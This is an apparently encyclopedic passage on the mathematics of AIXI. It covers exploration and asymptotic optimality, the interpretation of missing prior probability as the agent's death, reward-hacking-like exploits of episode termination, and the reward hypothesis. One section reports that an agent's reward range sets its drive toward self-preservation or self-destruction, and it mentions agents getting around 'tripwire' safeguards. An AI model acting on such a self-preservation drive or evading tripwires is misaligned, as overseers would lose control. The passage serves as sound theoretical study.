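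These priors come from odd choices of universal machine, but a simple rule against odd machines may not exclude them. Such a rule could require that the chosen machine and an ordinary one can each run the other's programs with only a few extra bits. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, the dogmatic machine needs at most seven extra bits to run ordinary programs when ε is 0.01. The ordinary machine also needs few extra bits to run the dogmatic machine's programs if the policy is simple, such as always pulling the first lever. Leike and Hutter add that the rule would only move the problem to the choice of the ordinary machine.

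Their other bad prior, the indifference prior, is for an agent with a fixed lifetime of *m* steps. If the agent has two actions, each program starts with *m* secret bits that determine at which steps to swap them. The environment's responses, averaged over all possible secrets, do not depend on what the agent does, so every policy looks equally good. The universal machine that defines this prior is easier to reject as unnatural, because its shortest program is longer than *m* bits.

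In one class of worlds without traps, a Bayesian agent's value is guaranteed to converge to the best possible value. This holds when the agent can observe the current state, no state is ever permanently out of reach, and the agent's effective horizon grows without limit.

### Acting well in the long run

Asymptotic optimality requires an agent to act well eventually, whatever it does at first. It is defined using the gap, at each step, between the best value still obtainable and the value of the agent's own policy. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment of a class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero in every environment of the class.

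Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard in all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some of them. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that no deterministic policy with a computable discount function meets the strong standard. Suppose going up gives a reward of 0.5 and going down gives 0. An agent that meets the standard must eventually stop making long runs of downward moves. But another computable environment is identical up to that point, and in it, after a long enough run of downward moves, every further downward move gives a reward of 1. The agent never makes a long enough run to discover this, so its value stays at least 1/4 below the best possible.

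The weak standard lets an agent keep testing forever, provided the tests take up a shrinking share of its life. This is possible with geometric discounting, because the steps that matter always lie within the same distance of the present. With quadratic weights, an adequate test at age *k* must last about *k* more steps, so the agent would have to spend a fixed share of its life on tests. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy meets even the weak standard with these weights. A growing horizon helps in bandits, where one pull is a short test, but it makes the weak standard unattainable when a test may have to last as long as the horizon.

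They also show that no computable deterministic policy can meet the weak standard. If a program can compute the policy, another program can compute an environment that predicts each of the policy's actions and gives a reward of 1 only for a different action.

Even an agent that meets these standards may end up in a terrible position. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out that the comparison starts from wherever the agent is, so an agent in a trap counts as optimal if no agent could do better from there. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) write that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because there might be treasure inside.

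### Making the agent explore more

One repair is to add exploration to an agent that otherwise acts on its best model. Lattimore and Hutter's agent takes the first environment on a list that fits its history and acts optimally for it. At each step *k*, it also starts a burst of log *k* random actions with probability 1/*k*. With geometric discounting, this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, with probability 1. Lattimore and Hutter expect that AIXI would be too if similar exploration were added.

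The agent gives up little reward by exploring, since it starts only about 14 bursts in its first million steps. But the guarantee is a long way off. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 459 steps, and a burst doesn't last that long until about step 10^199. Even then, the agent would have to choose the right sequence of actions by chance.

An agent called BayesExp explores more deliberately, in phases during which it maximises the information it expects to gain. It is weakly asymptotically optimal in probabilistic environments too, if its effective horizon grows more slowly than its age. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp must take actions that it expects to lose a great deal of reward or to be extremely dangerous.

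An agent that acts partly at random can meet the strong standard. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn about which environment it is in. Its value approaches the optimal value with probability 1 in all computable probabilistic environments, as long as its horizon has an upper limit.

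Thompson sampling explores without separate phases. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment over one effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap shrinks to zero in every environment of any countable class, even if the horizon grows in proportion to age. The probability of a large gap therefore also shrinks to zero, but large gaps can recur forever, so Thompson sampling does not meet the strong standard.

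Its regret is sublinear under two further conditions. The environment must allow the agent to recover from mistakes, with a loss that shrinks over time, and the discount weights must fall steadily, with a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. Power discounting fails the second condition. Geometric discounting meets it but makes the first very demanding, because the agent has to recover within a horizon that never grows. Leike and colleagues suggest weights of e^(−√*t*)/√*t*, which lie between the two. The horizon containing 99% of the weight is then about 940 steps at age 10,000 and 9,200 at age one million.

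Leike and colleagues also describe a bandit problem in which this exploration is wasteful. The first lever gives a reward of 0.995, one of 1,000 others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. A Bayesian agent with γ = 0.99 stays with the first lever and, over 1,000 steps, loses 5 compared with always pulling the best lever. Thompson sampling tries about 500 levers before it finds the best one, so it loses about 500. The Bayesian agent would take 100,000 steps to lose as much.

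Another route to asymptotic optimality is optimism, which Leike and colleagues credit to Peter Sunehag and Hutter. An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable possibility its evidence allows, so it would try the unknown lever however small *p* was. For the same reason, it would also pull the lever with no way back.

### Learning returns directly

AIQI, the agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, doesn't plan either. It has no model of its environment. For each action, it predicts the total reward over the next *H* steps if it takes that action and then follows its usual policy. It takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability it acts at random instead. Each total is known only after *H* steps, so AIQI uses *N* predictors in turn, each learning from every *N*th step. *N* has to be large enough that a predictor's earlier totals are known by its next turn.

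The guarantee is slightly weaker than strong asymptotic optimality. For any tolerance ε, the designer can choose the settings so that, with probability 1, the gap eventually falls to ε or less and stays there, in every environment in the class. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can do this when ε is below 1/4. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the theorem's settings are a random action about once every 10,000 steps, *H* = 917, at least 10,000 levels for the rounded totals, and *N* ≥ 1,307.

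The theorem requires the candidate predictors to include the correct one, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. This is hard to satisfy because the correct predictions depend on AIQI's own behaviour, which depends on its predictors. A known solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it.

The guarantee also applies only when AIQI learns from its own actions. Suppose a ten-step task gives a reward of 1 if every action is correct, 0 if the first action is correct but a later one is wrong, and 0.2 if the first action is wrong. If AIQI learns from the records of a careless agent that starts correctly but gets the rest right only one time in ten, it will value the correct first action at 0.1 and choose the wrong one. AIXI can learn from such records because it infers how the environment works. Hutter proved earlier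 that AIXI becomes optimal after watching another agent whenever some policy does.

A runnable version of AIQI outperformed MC-AIXI on three small games when both had limited computing time, largely because AIQI doesn't search through possible futures. MC-AIXI can still reach optimal play with far more computation.

AIQI never stops taking random actions, so traps remain a danger. If one of two actions is fatal at every step, an agent that acts randomly once in 10,000 steps will survive about 20,000 steps on average. This is compatible with the guarantee, because the small risk hardly lowers the discounted value before the fatal action, and no policy could do better afterwards.

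## How the sum treats the agent's own end

A fatal action can be modeled as a trap, after which every reward is 0. AIXI's mathematics also contains another kind of ending, in which the environment gives no further response. This ending comes from using computer programs as hypotheses and wasn't designed as a model of death.

### Why the probabilities fall short of 1

Some programs in AIXI's prior eventually stop printing responses, either because they halt or because they get stuck in an endless loop. Suppose two programs fit the history so far, with weights of 1/4 and 1/8. The first prints a response at every step, and the second never prints again. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, so the probabilities of all the possible next responses add up to only 2/3. Mathematicians call an assignment of probabilities that can add up to less than 1 in this way a semimeasure.

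Such programs can't simply be left out, because no algorithm can pick out exactly the ones that keep printing. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) explains why for the prediction of bits, with an argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam's 1963 criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Suppose a program could list every computable rule that always gives proper probabilities, and nothing else. A second program could then compute a weighted average of all their predictions, and this average would learn to predict any computable sequence. But a third program could compute the average's prediction at each step and print the bit with the lower probability. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the average never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2. So no program can produce such a list. An algorithm can easily list programs of every kind, including those that fall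 silent, but using them all leads to the missing probability.

### A missing probability as a chance of death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at the present step. For an environment ν, a history *h* and an action *a*, they define the shortfall, or semimeasure loss, as

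$$L_\nu(h\,a)=1-\sum_{o,r}\nu(o,r\mid h,a)$$

In the example with two programs, the probability of death is 1/3. Treating the shortfall as a probability of death fits the formal definition of an agent. A policy gives an action for every history, and a history always ends with a response. If no response comes, the policy has no new history to act on, so the agent perceives and does nothing more. The definition also covers any sequence of death probabilities, because there is always a semimeasure with exactly those shortfalls.

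Death can also be modeled as a state that the agent enters and never leaves. Martin and colleagues convert the semimeasure version into this one by adding a special response with a reward of 0. Its probability equals the shortfall, so the probabilities now add up to 1, and once it occurs it repeats forever. Every policy keeps the same value because the new terms in the sum are all 0. An agent that models its world with semimeasures therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, although its design doesn't specify this number.

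*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts the same interpretation but describes it in terms of the world, which may end, ending the agent too.

### Two ways to add up a life that ends

This equivalence depends on how the agent adds up its rewards. AIXI's equation includes a program only if it prints every response up to the last step, *m*. If a program stops one step earlier, the sum omits all the rewards the agent would have collected in the future that program describes. The backward calculation for AI-mu instead counts each reward in proportion to the probability of receiving it, whatever happens later. The first method gives the iterative value and the second gives the recursive value. They are equal whenever the probabilities add up to 1.

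Leike and Hutter give an example in which the recursive and iterative values rank two actions in opposite orders. One action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives 0.01, after which the environment continues forever without further reward. The recursive value of the first action is a hundred times that of the second. But the first action's iterative value is zero, because no future that begins with it lasts to the horizon, so an agent that maximizes iterative value chooses the second action.

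The iterative value began as a natural adaptation of the search methods that programs use in games like chess. Leike and Hutter do not argue about whether an agent should expect its environment to end, and prefer the recursive value for its computability. If no reward is negative, looking one step further can only add to the recursive sum, so a program can approach the total from below. The iterative sum can also fall, because a later ending cancels rewards already counted.

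### The price of a deadly risk

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Cole Wyeth and Hutter, describes what it calls a perilous environment. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but half the time the environment ends before the reward arrives. The discount is geometric with γ = 1/2, so the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and they add up to 1.

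An agent that always plays safe has a value of 1. If it always takes the risk, the first reward contributes 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2, since the agent has a one-half chance of receiving it. The second contributes 2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/8, the third 1/32, and the total is 2/3. The next reward has an expected size of 1 under either action, so the risky policy is worse only because the agent may lose all later rewards.

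A larger reward can make up for the risk. Let *R* be the risky reward, *p* the chance of dying and *w* the share of the remaining weight that falls on the present step. If the agent takes the risk once and then plays safe, its value is (1 − *p*)(*wR* + 1 − *w*), compared with 1 for always playing safe. The risk is worth taking if

$$R>1+\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1}{w}$$

The last factor, 1/*w*, is Hutter's quasi-horizon. The table gives the smallest risky reward the agent would accept when the safe reward is 1.

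| Discount function | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.5 | 1.002 | 1.02 | 3 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 1.10 | 2.01 | 101 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.999 | 2.00 | 11.1 | 1,001 |
| Quadratic, at age 10 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 12 |
| Quadratic, at age 1,000 | 2.00 | 11.1 | 1,002 |

With geometric discounting, the same thresholds apply to an agent that takes the risk at every step, because each time it survives it faces the same choice again. An agent with quadratic weights becomes more careful as it ages, since more of its weight falls on future rewards it could lose. An agent with a fixed lifetime becomes less careful, and at its last step it will accept a one-half chance of death for any reward above 2.

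On the usual 0-to-1 reward scale, an agent with γ = 0.99 would accept a 50% chance of death for the maximum reward only if the safe reward were below 1/101.

The iterative value of always taking the risk is 0 however large *R* is, because the chance of surviving *m* steps is 1/2^*m*, which shrinks to zero as the horizon grows.

### Where zero lies

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the choices of an agent that can't die, but an agent that may die receives the constant only while it is alive. In the perilous environment with γ = 1/2, an agent that always takes the risk can expect to be alive for only 1/3 of the total weight. Adding a constant *c* therefore raises the value of the safe policy by *c* and that of the risky policy by only *c*/3. The table adds a third option, an action that ends the environment at once and is always worth 0.

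| Added to every reward | Always safe | Always risky | Certain death | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | safe |
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | safe |
| −1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | risky |
| −3 | −2 | −0.33 | 0 | death |

The safe action pays exactly 1 less than the risky one in every row, and the dangers are identical.

Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about an agent that knows its environment. If no reward is negative and at least one available action has a positive value, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately. If every reward is negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best when they run from −1 to 0, so they argue that the range of rewards sets the strength of the agent's drive to preserve itself. The first theorem covers only certain death, however,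 and an agent with positive rewards will still accept a large risk of dying if the possible reward is large enough.

Designers can avoid the reversal by including death as an explicit state and shifting its reward along with the others. They then have to decide how bad death is compared with everything else, which the semimeasure otherwise determines.

Ordinary machine learning has a similar problem with the end of a training episode. Many programs for imitation learning, in which an agent learns from demonstrations, wrongly give a value of 0 to the state that ends an episode. *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks, includes two that detect this error. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode early. Each step gives a reward of 1 in one task and −1 in the other. A program biased towards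 stopping early does well when the reward is −1 and badly when it is 1, whether or not it has learned anything.

Simulated robots can have the same problem. The simulation commonly stops when the robot loses its balance, and if the reward at every step is negative, falling over at once can be a good strategy. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows this for a pendulum that a controller must keep upright. The usual remedy is an "alive bonus", a fixed amount added to the reward at every step before the end, which moves the zero point of the reward scale. A penalty for ending the simulation also works.

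Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard. Other "tripwire" proposals require people to specify a condition that the agent must not violate, and a sufficiently intelligent agent might find a way around it. An agent with only negative rewards would need no such condition, because it would have a reason to destroy itself as soon as it could, instead of making itself more intelligent. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent is dangerous too, and that a reasonably safe way for it to end itself would be hard to design.

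### What survival teaches AIXI

AIXI doesn't know its chance of dying and has to estimate it from experience, which can never include its own death. For any dangerous environment there is a harmless twin, in which the probabilities of the responses are scaled up at each step until they add up to 1. Both give the same probabilities for what the agent will see if it survives. Each time the agent survives a step that has a chance *p* of death in the dangerous environment, the odds that it is in that environment and not the twin are multiplied by 1 − *p*. If the chance is 10%, surviving 44 steps reduces these odds by a factor of about 100. Martin and colleagues prove that the odds never rise, because only the agent's death could raise them, and it learns nothing after dying.

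This can affect what the agent does. Suppose an agent with γ = 1/2 is in the perilous environment but thinks there is a 30% chance that the risky action is harmless. Always taking the risk is worth 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 2/3, or about 1.07, so the agent prefers it to playing safe. If the agent survives ten steps, it will be 99.8% sure that the action is harmless, because it would have had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving that long if the action were deadly.

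The agent would never try the risky action if it thought the action had less than a 25% chance of being harmless. The unknown lever in the earlier example was worth pulling at a much lower chance of success because the agent could return to the lever it knew after a bad result, but here it can't act after a bad result.

Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step, given the actions it actually takes, converges to 0 with probability 1, whether the environment is safe or dangerous. The proof applies Solomonoff's bound on prediction errors to the harmless twin, because AIXI's predictions approach the twin's behavior rather than the true environment's. If the danger is constant, few agents live long enough to get near this limit. With a 10% chance of death at each step, only about one in 38,000 survives 100 steps. The result matters more where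 the danger fades or the agent can avoid it.

AIXI may still believe that some other action would kill it. In another example, an agent can either stay where it is, which is safe, or jump off a cliff, which is fatal. If it never jumps, its experience gives it no reason to doubt that jumping would kill it. Martin and colleagues therefore distinguish an agent that learns it will live forever from one that learns it is immortal. AIXI becomes sure that it is immortal only by taking risks and surviving them.

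### Ignorance instead of death

In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter questioned whether the missing probability has anything to do with death. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match an agent's chance of dying. A program can stop printing because of how it is written, at a point where nothing threatens the agent. And an agent whose machinery had been destroyed might be better described by a program that goes on printing blank observations. (What AIXI can know about damage to its own body is a separate problem.)

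On their alternative view, a program that stops has merely failed to predict what comes next. The missing probability then represents ignorance. It belongs to the possible continuations of the history, but nothing determines how to divide it among them. The agent therefore has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing probability.

To choose an action, the agent must assign a value to each policy. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a kind of average that Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954 for probabilities that don't add up in the normal way. In this setting, it gives the lowest expected value under any distribution in the set. Wherever probability is missing, the agent assumes the worst possible continuation from that point, then averages as usual.

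If the possible rewards include 0 and none is negative, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. This adds nothing to what the agent has already earned, so the Choquet integral equals the recursive value. The two interpretations therefore lead to the same behaviour for AIXI with its usual rewards.

These treatments can lead to different behaviour in the perilous environment, where the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. The worst continuation there is a reward of 1 at every step. An agent that always takes the risk loses 2/3 of the total weight on average, so assuming this continuation for the lost weight adds 2/3 to its recursive value of 2/3. The total of 4/3 is more than the safe policy's value, which is 1 under every treatment. Solomonoff's normalisation instead scales the remaining probabilities up to sum to 1, which makes the risky action look harmless.

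| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of always taking the risk |
|---|---|
| Iterative value: count only futures that never end | 0 |
| Recursive value: count rewards up to the end | 2/3 |
| Choquet integral: assume the worst possible rewards afterwards | 4/3 |
| Normalisation: rescale the remaining probabilities | 2 |

The Choquet integral removes the problem of the zero point. If a designer adds a constant to every reward, the worst possible reward rises by the same amount, so the value of every policy does too. An agent whose rewards run from −1 to 0 would treat the end of its history as a reward of −1 forever and would try to avoid it. But the agent's choice can depend on which rewards the designer lists as possible. If the designer of the perilous environment adds 0 to the list, the value of always taking the risk falls from 4/3 to 2/3 and the agent avoids the risk, even though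 no action gives a reward of 0.

Wyeth and Hutter also find that the Choquet integral has a computational advantage, including for utility functions that depend on the whole history and aren't just sums of rewards. If a program can approximate the utility function from below, a program can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. This is generally not possible when death ends the sum and some rewards are negative. However, the Choquet integral never makes an ending better than the worst way of continuing, so it can't describe an agent for which death would be a relief.

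Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether the agent should be so pessimistic. Treating the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and they suggest looking for a form of normalisation with a good philosophical justification. The July 2026 launch announcement of AIXI Labs, a safety research organisation built around the theory, listed how an ideal predictor should normalise the universal prior as an unsettled question.

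One can also build a prior with no missing probability. Wyeth (2026), in *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, proves that a program can approximate a weighted average of all and only the computable rules that give proper probabilities. Hutter and Andrej Muchnik had conjectured that this was impossible. The method repairs defective programs instead of trying to identify them. It accepts the probabilities a program gives for as long as they are consistent, and fills in the rest once the program contradicts itself or gets stuck. Programs that need no repair stay the same. This doesn't conflict with Putnam's argument, because the new prior is only limit computable.

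The new prior does worse than Solomonoff's on some infinite sequences, but Wyeth considers it a reasonable alternative and notes that it would simplify the mathematics of AIXI. Every history would then be endless, so death could appear only as an event within a history, such as an unbroken run of blank observations. The rewards that came with those observations would determine how bad death was.

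## Which preferences a sum of rewards can express

A designer can make AIXI avoid or seek death by choosing the rewards. But rewards affect AIXI's choices only through their weighted sum, which limits the preferences it can have. Each step adds its own contribution regardless of the other steps. An agent with a lifetime of four steps is therefore indifferent between rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0. With γ = 0.9, rewards that alternate between 1 and 0 forever are worth as much as a steady reward of about 0.526. AIXI also values a gamble at its average total, so an even chance of 10 or 0 is worth as much as a certain 5.

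The standard economic model of choice over time also adds up discounted utilities. Lattimore and Hutter list "utility independence" among its limitations, meaning that a sum cannot represent a preference for a "relatively flat well-being profile" over one with sharp ups and downs, or the reverse. A related limitation, "consumption independence", is that someone who prefers pizza to Chinese food on one day has to prefer it every day.

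They reply by letting rewards depend on the whole history. Their example is a diner who prefers pizza but dislikes eating the same food twice in a row.

| Previous evening | Reward for pizza | Reward for Chinese food |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Pizza | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Chinese food | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Over six evenings, eating pizza every time gives a total reward of 4.5, while alternating, starting with pizza, gives 5.4. The agent still adds up its rewards, but those rewards reflect the diner's boredom.

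Lattimore and Hutter think that this largely removes both limitations. It works for the diner, but for the roller-coaster it comes at a price. The sum still can't distinguish two sequences of rewards with the same total, so a designer who dislikes ups and downs has to lower the reward whenever well-being swings. The reward then no longer measures how good a step is in itself. (Whether people judge their own experiences by adding them up is a separate question.)

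### Turning a ranking of whole lives into rewards

Suppose a designer wants an agent to judge a four-step life by its worst step. A sum of rewards can express this preference, even though a sum of well-being can't. The designer tracks the lowest well-being so far, starting at 1, and makes each reward equal to the change in that value.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
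| Well-being in the uneven life | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Reward | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Well-being in the steady life | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Reward | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The uneven life has more well-being in total, but the steady life has the higher total reward, because its worst step is better.

The same method works for any utility function *u* of a finished history. The designer also gives each unfinished history a utility, and sets the reward at step *t* to the change:

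$$r_t=u(h_t)-u(h_{t-1}),\qquad r_1+\dots+r_m=u(h_m)-u(h_0)$$

The intermediate terms cancel, and *u*(*h*₀) is the same for every history, so the total reward ranks histories exactly as *u* does. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses this telescoping sum to split a single score for a whole sequence into one term per step.

The rewards in the table are negative because the record can only fall. The designer can avoid negative rewards by giving each unfinished history the lowest utility it could still end up with, which never falls as the history grows. In the example, the worst step could still be 0 until the life ends, so the agent receives 0 for three steps and then 0.3 or 0.5 at the end. An agent that always completes its life acts the same way under either set of rewards. For an agent that might die early, the utility assigned to the unfinished history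 determines how bad death is, and the lowest-utility rule gives the same answer as the Choquet integral.

For an endless life with weights γ_t, each change has to be divided by the weight of its step:

$$r_t=\frac{u(h_t)-u(h_{t-1})}{\gamma_t}$$

We can assign each unfinished history any utility between the lowest and highest utilities of its possible continuations. If *u* is continuous, these bounds approach each other as the history grows, so the weighted sum of rewards converges to the utility of the whole history minus the constant *u*(*h*₀).

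However, the rewards may have to grow as the weights shrink. If an event at step 100 should raise utility by 0.1, it needs a reward of 1,000 with weights of 1/*k*² and about 3,800 with weights of 0.9^*k*. AIXI's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with fixed weights they can represent *u* only if *u* can be rescaled so that events after any given step never change it by more than the total weight of the later steps.

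A designer who can also choose the weights can always meet this condition if each step has finitely many possible actions and responses. The designer can set the weight remaining after each step equal to the largest difference that later events could still make to utility. Rewards between 0 and 1 can then express any continuous ranking of histories, but the designer has to fit the discount function to that ranking.

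A sum of rewards can express a ranking that isn't continuous only if the rewards are unbounded or the weights have an infinite sum. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) proves that the total is a continuous function of the history if the rewards are bounded and the discount factor always stays below some fixed number less than 1, even when both depend on the history. Such rewards therefore can't rank endless lives by their worst step. A life with a single terrible moment at step one million is identical to a perfect life for the first 999,999 steps, but under that standard it is as bad as a life can be.

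### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that any goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which preferences this reward hypothesis covers. They start with an agent that has preferences between gambles over finite histories, and first require the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to justify expected utility:

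- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles, though it may be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, this remains so when each is mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

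The last axiom, which concerns probabilities and is separate from the continuity of *u* over histories, rules out absolute priorities. Suppose a self-driving taxi prefers a safe fast trip to a safe slow one, but prefers the safe slow trip to any trip with a chance of an accident, however small. Then no mixture of a safe fast trip and an accident is exactly as good as the safe slow trip.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if the expected value of some utility function of histories represents them. The telescoping sum then gives the rewards, so Bowling and colleagues consider the hypothesis trivially true if rewards can depend on the whole history. They object that computing such rewards can require a complete memory of the past, which a limited agent or observer may not have.

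They therefore look for Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest observation and action. This takes a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that adding the same step *x* to the beginning of two histories always multiplies the difference between them by the same number γ(*x*), which lies between 0 and 1. If γ(*x*) is 1, for example, and the agent faces an even chance of two histories, it doesn't care which of them begins with the extra step. The five axioms hold if and only if there are Markov rewards such that

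$$u(x\,h)=r(x)+\gamma(x)\,u(h)$$

The diner's preferences break the fifth axiom. On its own, an evening of pizza is better than one of Chinese food by 0.2, but after an evening of pizza, a second is worse than Chinese food by 0.1, so γ would have to be −0.5. The axiom holds if each observation includes the previous evening's meal, because the latest step then contains everything the reward depends on.

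Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one, an agent has two rooms and two actions, and should take a different action in each room, in either order. The right action in one room depends on what the agent does in the other, so no reward for single actions can rank the two acceptable policies above the others. They also give an efficient algorithm that decides whether a Markov reward can express a given task and constructs one if it can.

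The theorem by Bowling and colleagues also depends on how they compare policies. They count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the agent always finds the first policy's histories so far at least as good as the second's. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this a natural choice but only one of several.

### Discounting that depends on the situation

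The fifth axiom lets the discount vary from step to step. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had argued that a fixed discount γ rules out reasonable preferences. In his example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a low path (utility 100), a middle path (0) or a high path (50). It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Pitis also assigns utilities to four other plans. A three-state model with γ = 0.9 can fit those four plans and the high path, but it then gives the low path −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. Every other fixed γ also reverses it.

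Pitis derives a more general form of discounting from seven axioms. One of them, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank plans for what follows an action in the same way before and after taking it. The agent's utilities before and after the action must then represent the same preferences over gambles, so they can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. The constant is the reward for the action, and the factor is its discount:

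$$U(s,a,\pi)=R(s,a)+\delta(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,U(s',\pi)\,]$$

Here *s* is the present state, *a* is the action, *s′* is the next state and π is the policy followed from then on. The factor δ can differ between actions and can exceed 1, as long as the distant future eventually stops mattering.

For any fixed γ, Pitis can still construct rewards that rank the truly best policy first and give it the right value. But these rewards may misorder worse policies, which matters if the agent can't find the best one. The construction also uses the best policy for a particular environment, so it doesn't help much if the designer doesn't know which environment the agent will face.

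### Which results apply to AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter remark in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that results on the reward hypothesis typically rest on Markov assumptions that don't hold for AIXI. This is true of Abel and colleagues, who start from a finite set of states, and of Pitis, who assumes that preferences depend only on the present state and not on how the agent got there. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) also rely on Markov assumptions in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. They prove that, under their axioms, some optimal policy depends only on the present state, provided every policy has a well-defined value. If the model's states don't include the last meal, a diner following such a policy couldn't deliberately alternate between dishes.

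The objection applies less to Bowling and colleagues. They allow environments as general as AIXI's, and their Markov requirement comes only from the fifth axiom. AIXI doesn't need that axiom, because its rewards may depend on the entire history. The first four axioms are enough for finite lives, but for endless lives the utility function must also be continuous over histories.

Pitis suggests a way to meet the Markov assumption. If two histories end in the same state and lead to the same preferences between future plans, the agent can treat them as one. Each group of such histories then becomes a state, though there may be infinitely many groups, even uncountably many. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, uses a stricter rule for lives of limited length. Two histories belong together only if they end in the same state, each plan is as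 good after one as after the other, and this remains true whatever step comes next. Haskell proves that this gives the smallest memory from which the agent can work out its preferences step by step. For the diner, that memory is the last meal. For AIXI, nothing less than the whole history is guaranteed to be enough.

### AIXI with a utility function

Instead of translating a ranking of histories into rewards, a designer can give it to AIXI directly. Heinisch proposed this for an agent with a finite lifetime, and Wyeth and Hutter define it for endless histories as well. In their version, the environment needs to send only observations, and the agent follows the policy

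$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\xi^\pi\,[\,u(a_1o_1a_2o_2\ldots)\,]$$

where ξ is the universal prior and *u* gives every history a utility of at least 0. If the designer treats missing probability as death, *u* must also cover histories that end.

Wyeth and Hutter require *u* to be continuous, so the highest and lowest utilities among a history's possible continuations must approach the same number as the history grows. This guarantees that a best policy exists. The argument starts with an infinite sequence of policies whose values approach the highest possible value. There are finitely many first actions, so infinitely many of these policies share a first action. Infinitely many of those also agree on what to do after every possible first observation, and the same holds at each later step. Following these shared choices gives a single policy, and continuity ensures that it achieves the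 highest value.

The waiting problem has no best policy because it breaks this condition. Acting at step *t* gives a utility of 1 − 1/*t* and never acting gives 0, so however long the agent has waited, its utility could still end up close to 1 or at 0.

The agent can get around this by accepting a small loss. At the first step, it can commit to any policy whose utility is within 0.01 of the upper limit, such as acting at step 100. A designer could also make *u* continuous by giving endless waiting a utility of 1, but then endless waiting would be the best policy.

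Utility functions of this kind can represent goals that involve no outside reward. Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, for example, explore because they value surprise. But rewards with specially fitted weights could rank endless histories at least as finely as a continuous utility function does. With a utility function, though, the designer builds the preferences into the agent instead of relying on the environment to send the right rewards.

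A larger change is to let utility depend on the program that generates the world, along with the agent's actions. A utility *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a_m*) then replaces the total reward inside the sum over programs in AIXI's equation. Two programs that produce identical observations can have different utilities, so the agent can have preferences about things it never observes. In either case, somebody has to write the utility function. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a note on the 2025 paper, Wyeth doubts that it is easy to find one that is both safe and useful.

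### Attitudes to risk

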